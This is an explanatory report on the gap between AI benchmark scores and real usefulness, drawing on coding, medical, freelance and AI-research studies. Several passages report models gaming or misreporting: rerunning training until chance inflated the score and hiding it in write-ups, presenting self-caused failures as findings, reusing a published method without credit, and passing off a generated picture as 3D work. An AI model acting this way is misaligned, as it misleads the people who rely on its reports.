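Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch did not fix the reported problem, it broke other code, or it worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The benchmark's tests should have caught the first two kinds of mistake. Rejecting a patch for the third reason applies a stricter standard than SWE-bench, which tests only whether the code works. Claude Opus 4 passed barely more reviews than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

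The setup also put the models at a disadvantage because each had one attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems and does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

METR also looked for the opposite error, valid patches that the tests reject, and found it in one of 27 tasks. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests far more often, but it examined only tasks that a strong model kept failing. Such errors are to be expected because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains, the tests come from code changes that people made and were meant to validate those specific changes.

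An earlier, smaller study found worse results. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff then examined 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, though, so the true acceptance rate for passing patches could be as high as 60%. The tasks were also much larger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines of code, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR also counted missing tests against the model, while maintainers in the later study were told to ignore them.

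All four passing patches lacked adequate tests and three lacked adequate documentation, but only one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make them acceptable, while people had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch. A patch that no maintainer would accept might therefore still save time.

### Whether developers finish sooner

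Those 18 tasks came from a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025 to test this directly. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20%.

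The leading models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without help. That does not contradict the trial, because a model can solve a good share of tasks alone and still save its user nothing. Suppose a task takes 78 minutes by hand, and it takes 20 minutes to instruct the model, wait and check the result. If the patch works, the developer spends another 26 minutes cleaning it up. If it fails, the developer does the whole task by hand. With a 38% success rate, the average time is:

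0.38 × (20 + 26) + 0.62 × (20 + 78) ≈ 78 minutes

The developer saves no time overall and would lose time if checking took slightly longer. The benchmark score counts successes without subtracting the time lost to failures.

The trial's result also depended on who took part. These developers knew their projects well enough to work fast without help, and they knew unwritten conventions that the models couldn't access. Someone new to a project might have gained more, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to how even the models of early 2025 affected programmers in general.

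METR began a second round in August 2025 with newer tools. In its February 2026 update, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. The true savings may have been larger, because some developers left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, to avoid doing them without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also reports that many developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to measure. METR is redesigning the study for these reasons.

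Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, takes the opposite view and calls SWE-bench a reliable proxy for coding ability. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that most people he meets at leading AI labs now code entirely through AI systems. This is good evidence that the tools have become useful, since professionals would be unlikely to keep using them otherwise. It is weaker evidence of how much time they save, because developers in METR's first trial misjudged this by almost 40 percentage points. Clark also cites Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That score is about ten points above the ceiling implied by OpenAI's list of faulty tasks, so the model must have passed many tasks that OpenAI considered nearly or completely impossible to solve honestly.

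### Medical advice and the people who ask for it

People using a model can leave out information that the model would have handled correctly. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmark papers, also led a medical trial that shows this, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). The trial asked 1,298 members of the British public to read short medical scenarios, name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

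| | Relevant condition named | Right level of care chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People with a model did no better on either question than people who used their own sources.

In the conversations, users often left out details from the full scenario, and the models mentioned a relevant condition only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. Even when a model did mention one, users often did not include it in their final answers. The models typically suggested more than one condition, and a person without medical training had little basis for choosing between them. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

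Since the models and scenarios were the same in both rows, accuracy in naming medical conditions fell about 60 points because of the conversation, not because the models lacked medical knowledge. The models' own weakness explains more of the errors in choosing the right level of care, since they chose correctly only 56.3% of the time even with the full scenario. People using them did about 12 points worse.

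Both the users and the models contributed to what went wrong in the conversations. A doctor would ask about missing symptoms, and a model could do the same. An exam question supplies every relevant fact, so it cannot test whether a model knows what to ask. Having another model play the patient did not solve this problem, because results with simulated patients did not predict how real people would fare. The trial is also limited because its participants acted out a written case instead of describing their own symptoms, and its three models date from 2024.

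### Freelance projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) tested AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the 240 projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and took professionals more than 6,000 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. People compare the result with the professional's version. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

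The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results, along with those of an automated judge that the center built to see whether it could replace the human ones:

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
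| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |

Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of 240 projects and has a margin of error of nearly five points. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the first published figure, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. None of these models is among the leaders of late 2026, so the best current models can probably do more.

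Better setups contributed to the rise. The newer agents could operate more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticized each result until the first agent had fixed it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

The automated judge more than doubled both scores, although it ranked the models almost correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of a bathroom but delivered an attractive picture of it made with an image generator. A judge can only discover this by opening the 3D file, and current agents are still poor at using 3D software. Using this judge would have been enough to make a benchmark overstate the models' ability.

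AI does much worse on the index than on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) note in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 74.9% of GDPval comparisons but on only 2.5% of the index's freelance projects. Both benchmarks compare a model's work with a professional's, so most of the gap probably comes from the tasks. Half of the freelance projects took the professional more than 11 hours, and many require video, audio or 3D models.

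Even a high score on the freelance projects would not mean that AI could replace the freelancers, who also have to find out what their clients want. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect such scores to rise along with practical usefulness, but point out that each task is well defined and largely self-contained.

Epoch AI tried to include more of this surrounding work by testing models on its own employees' tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its staff, but their work on every task would still have needed revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about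 the models it was testing. In November, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch AI's benchmark index, did not meet the standard either.

Much of this gap arises because every part of a task has to be good enough. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% each, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. Moderate gains on the requirements can therefore produce a sudden gain in usable work. The results slightly understate what AI can do at Epoch AI, because Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

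An average score also doesn't show how bad the failures are. Perrett and colleagues had OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 enter a 2016 statistics competition 20 times. Each entry was a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets that the contestants could not see. Three of the programs did not run. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries, and none matched the best. Five made extreme errors, two of them more than 100 billion times the natural spread of the data. A benchmark that scores each answer as right or wrong would count these extreme errors the same as near misses.

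The comparison with the human teams is not quite equal, since each team presumably submitted its best attempt, while Perrett and colleagues counted everything the model wrote. Running each program on made-up data would have exposed the ones that crashed and probably the most extreme errors, but a user who asks once and trusts the result would not do this check.

### Inventing a training method

Labs also use benchmark scores to judge how close AI is to doing AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test this more directly. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method for training language models and asked each to invent a better one. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen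 the SDPO paper. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours and had no internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training, and at equal training time its legitimate part achieved 15%. The method seems to have come from existing methods that the model had access to. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen (2026).

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, even though their reasoning included the fact that this would inflate the result. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A headline score taken from the models' reports would have been wrong, and the researchers had to check everything by hand.

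The standard was also very high, because SDPO worked well enough to publish and most ideas that researchers try do not. Owen and Bye compare the models with that success rather than with what a typical researcher could do with the same time and equipment, so 15% does not mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher. A fairer baseline would be the number of researchers who came close to SDPO when several were given the same task.

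Newer models could not take the same test because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so in its write-up. Neither it nor Claude Fable 5.1 matched the original, so the models had difficulty carrying out an idea even when they did not have to invent it.

The AI company Prime Intellect found a similar pattern in a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no model produced a fundamentally new method. Fable 5's 2% score on Epoch AI's test therefore understates how useful it can be for improving a method by combining known ones.

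### Results that ran ahead of the scores

Models have done things in mathematics that their benchmark scores could not have shown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a research mathematics benchmark, and says that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. A benchmark with stored answers can only contain problems that somebody has already solved, so a score near the maximum cannot distinguish a model that has mastered known mathematics from one that can also solve open problems. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

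A low success rate can also produce important results. In October 2026, OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model had attempted about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, as Mowshowitz reported that month in *New Math from OpenAI*. Its success rate was about 9%, far below the 98% on FrontierMath, but it still produced hundreds of new results, and mathematicians can ignore the failures.

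Repeated attempts widen the gap between a score and what a model can achieve. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem and makes n independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, a benchmark that allows one attempt will almost always record a failure. If attempts were independent, a thousand of them would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain from extra attempts is smaller.

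Making many attempts helps only if someone can easily tell which one is right. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof, and a false proof cannot pass by luck. In Epoch AI's research test, each attempt used computing time and the measurements were noisy, so repeated attempts produced false successes. Participants in Bean's medical trial could not check a diagnosis at all, and a second suggestion could make their decision harder.

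A poor test setup can hide ability too, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol also did better with a setup that preserved its reasoning. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much output, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Companies that build products around a model have a strong incentive to make such improvements, so their results can exceed a score from the standard setup.
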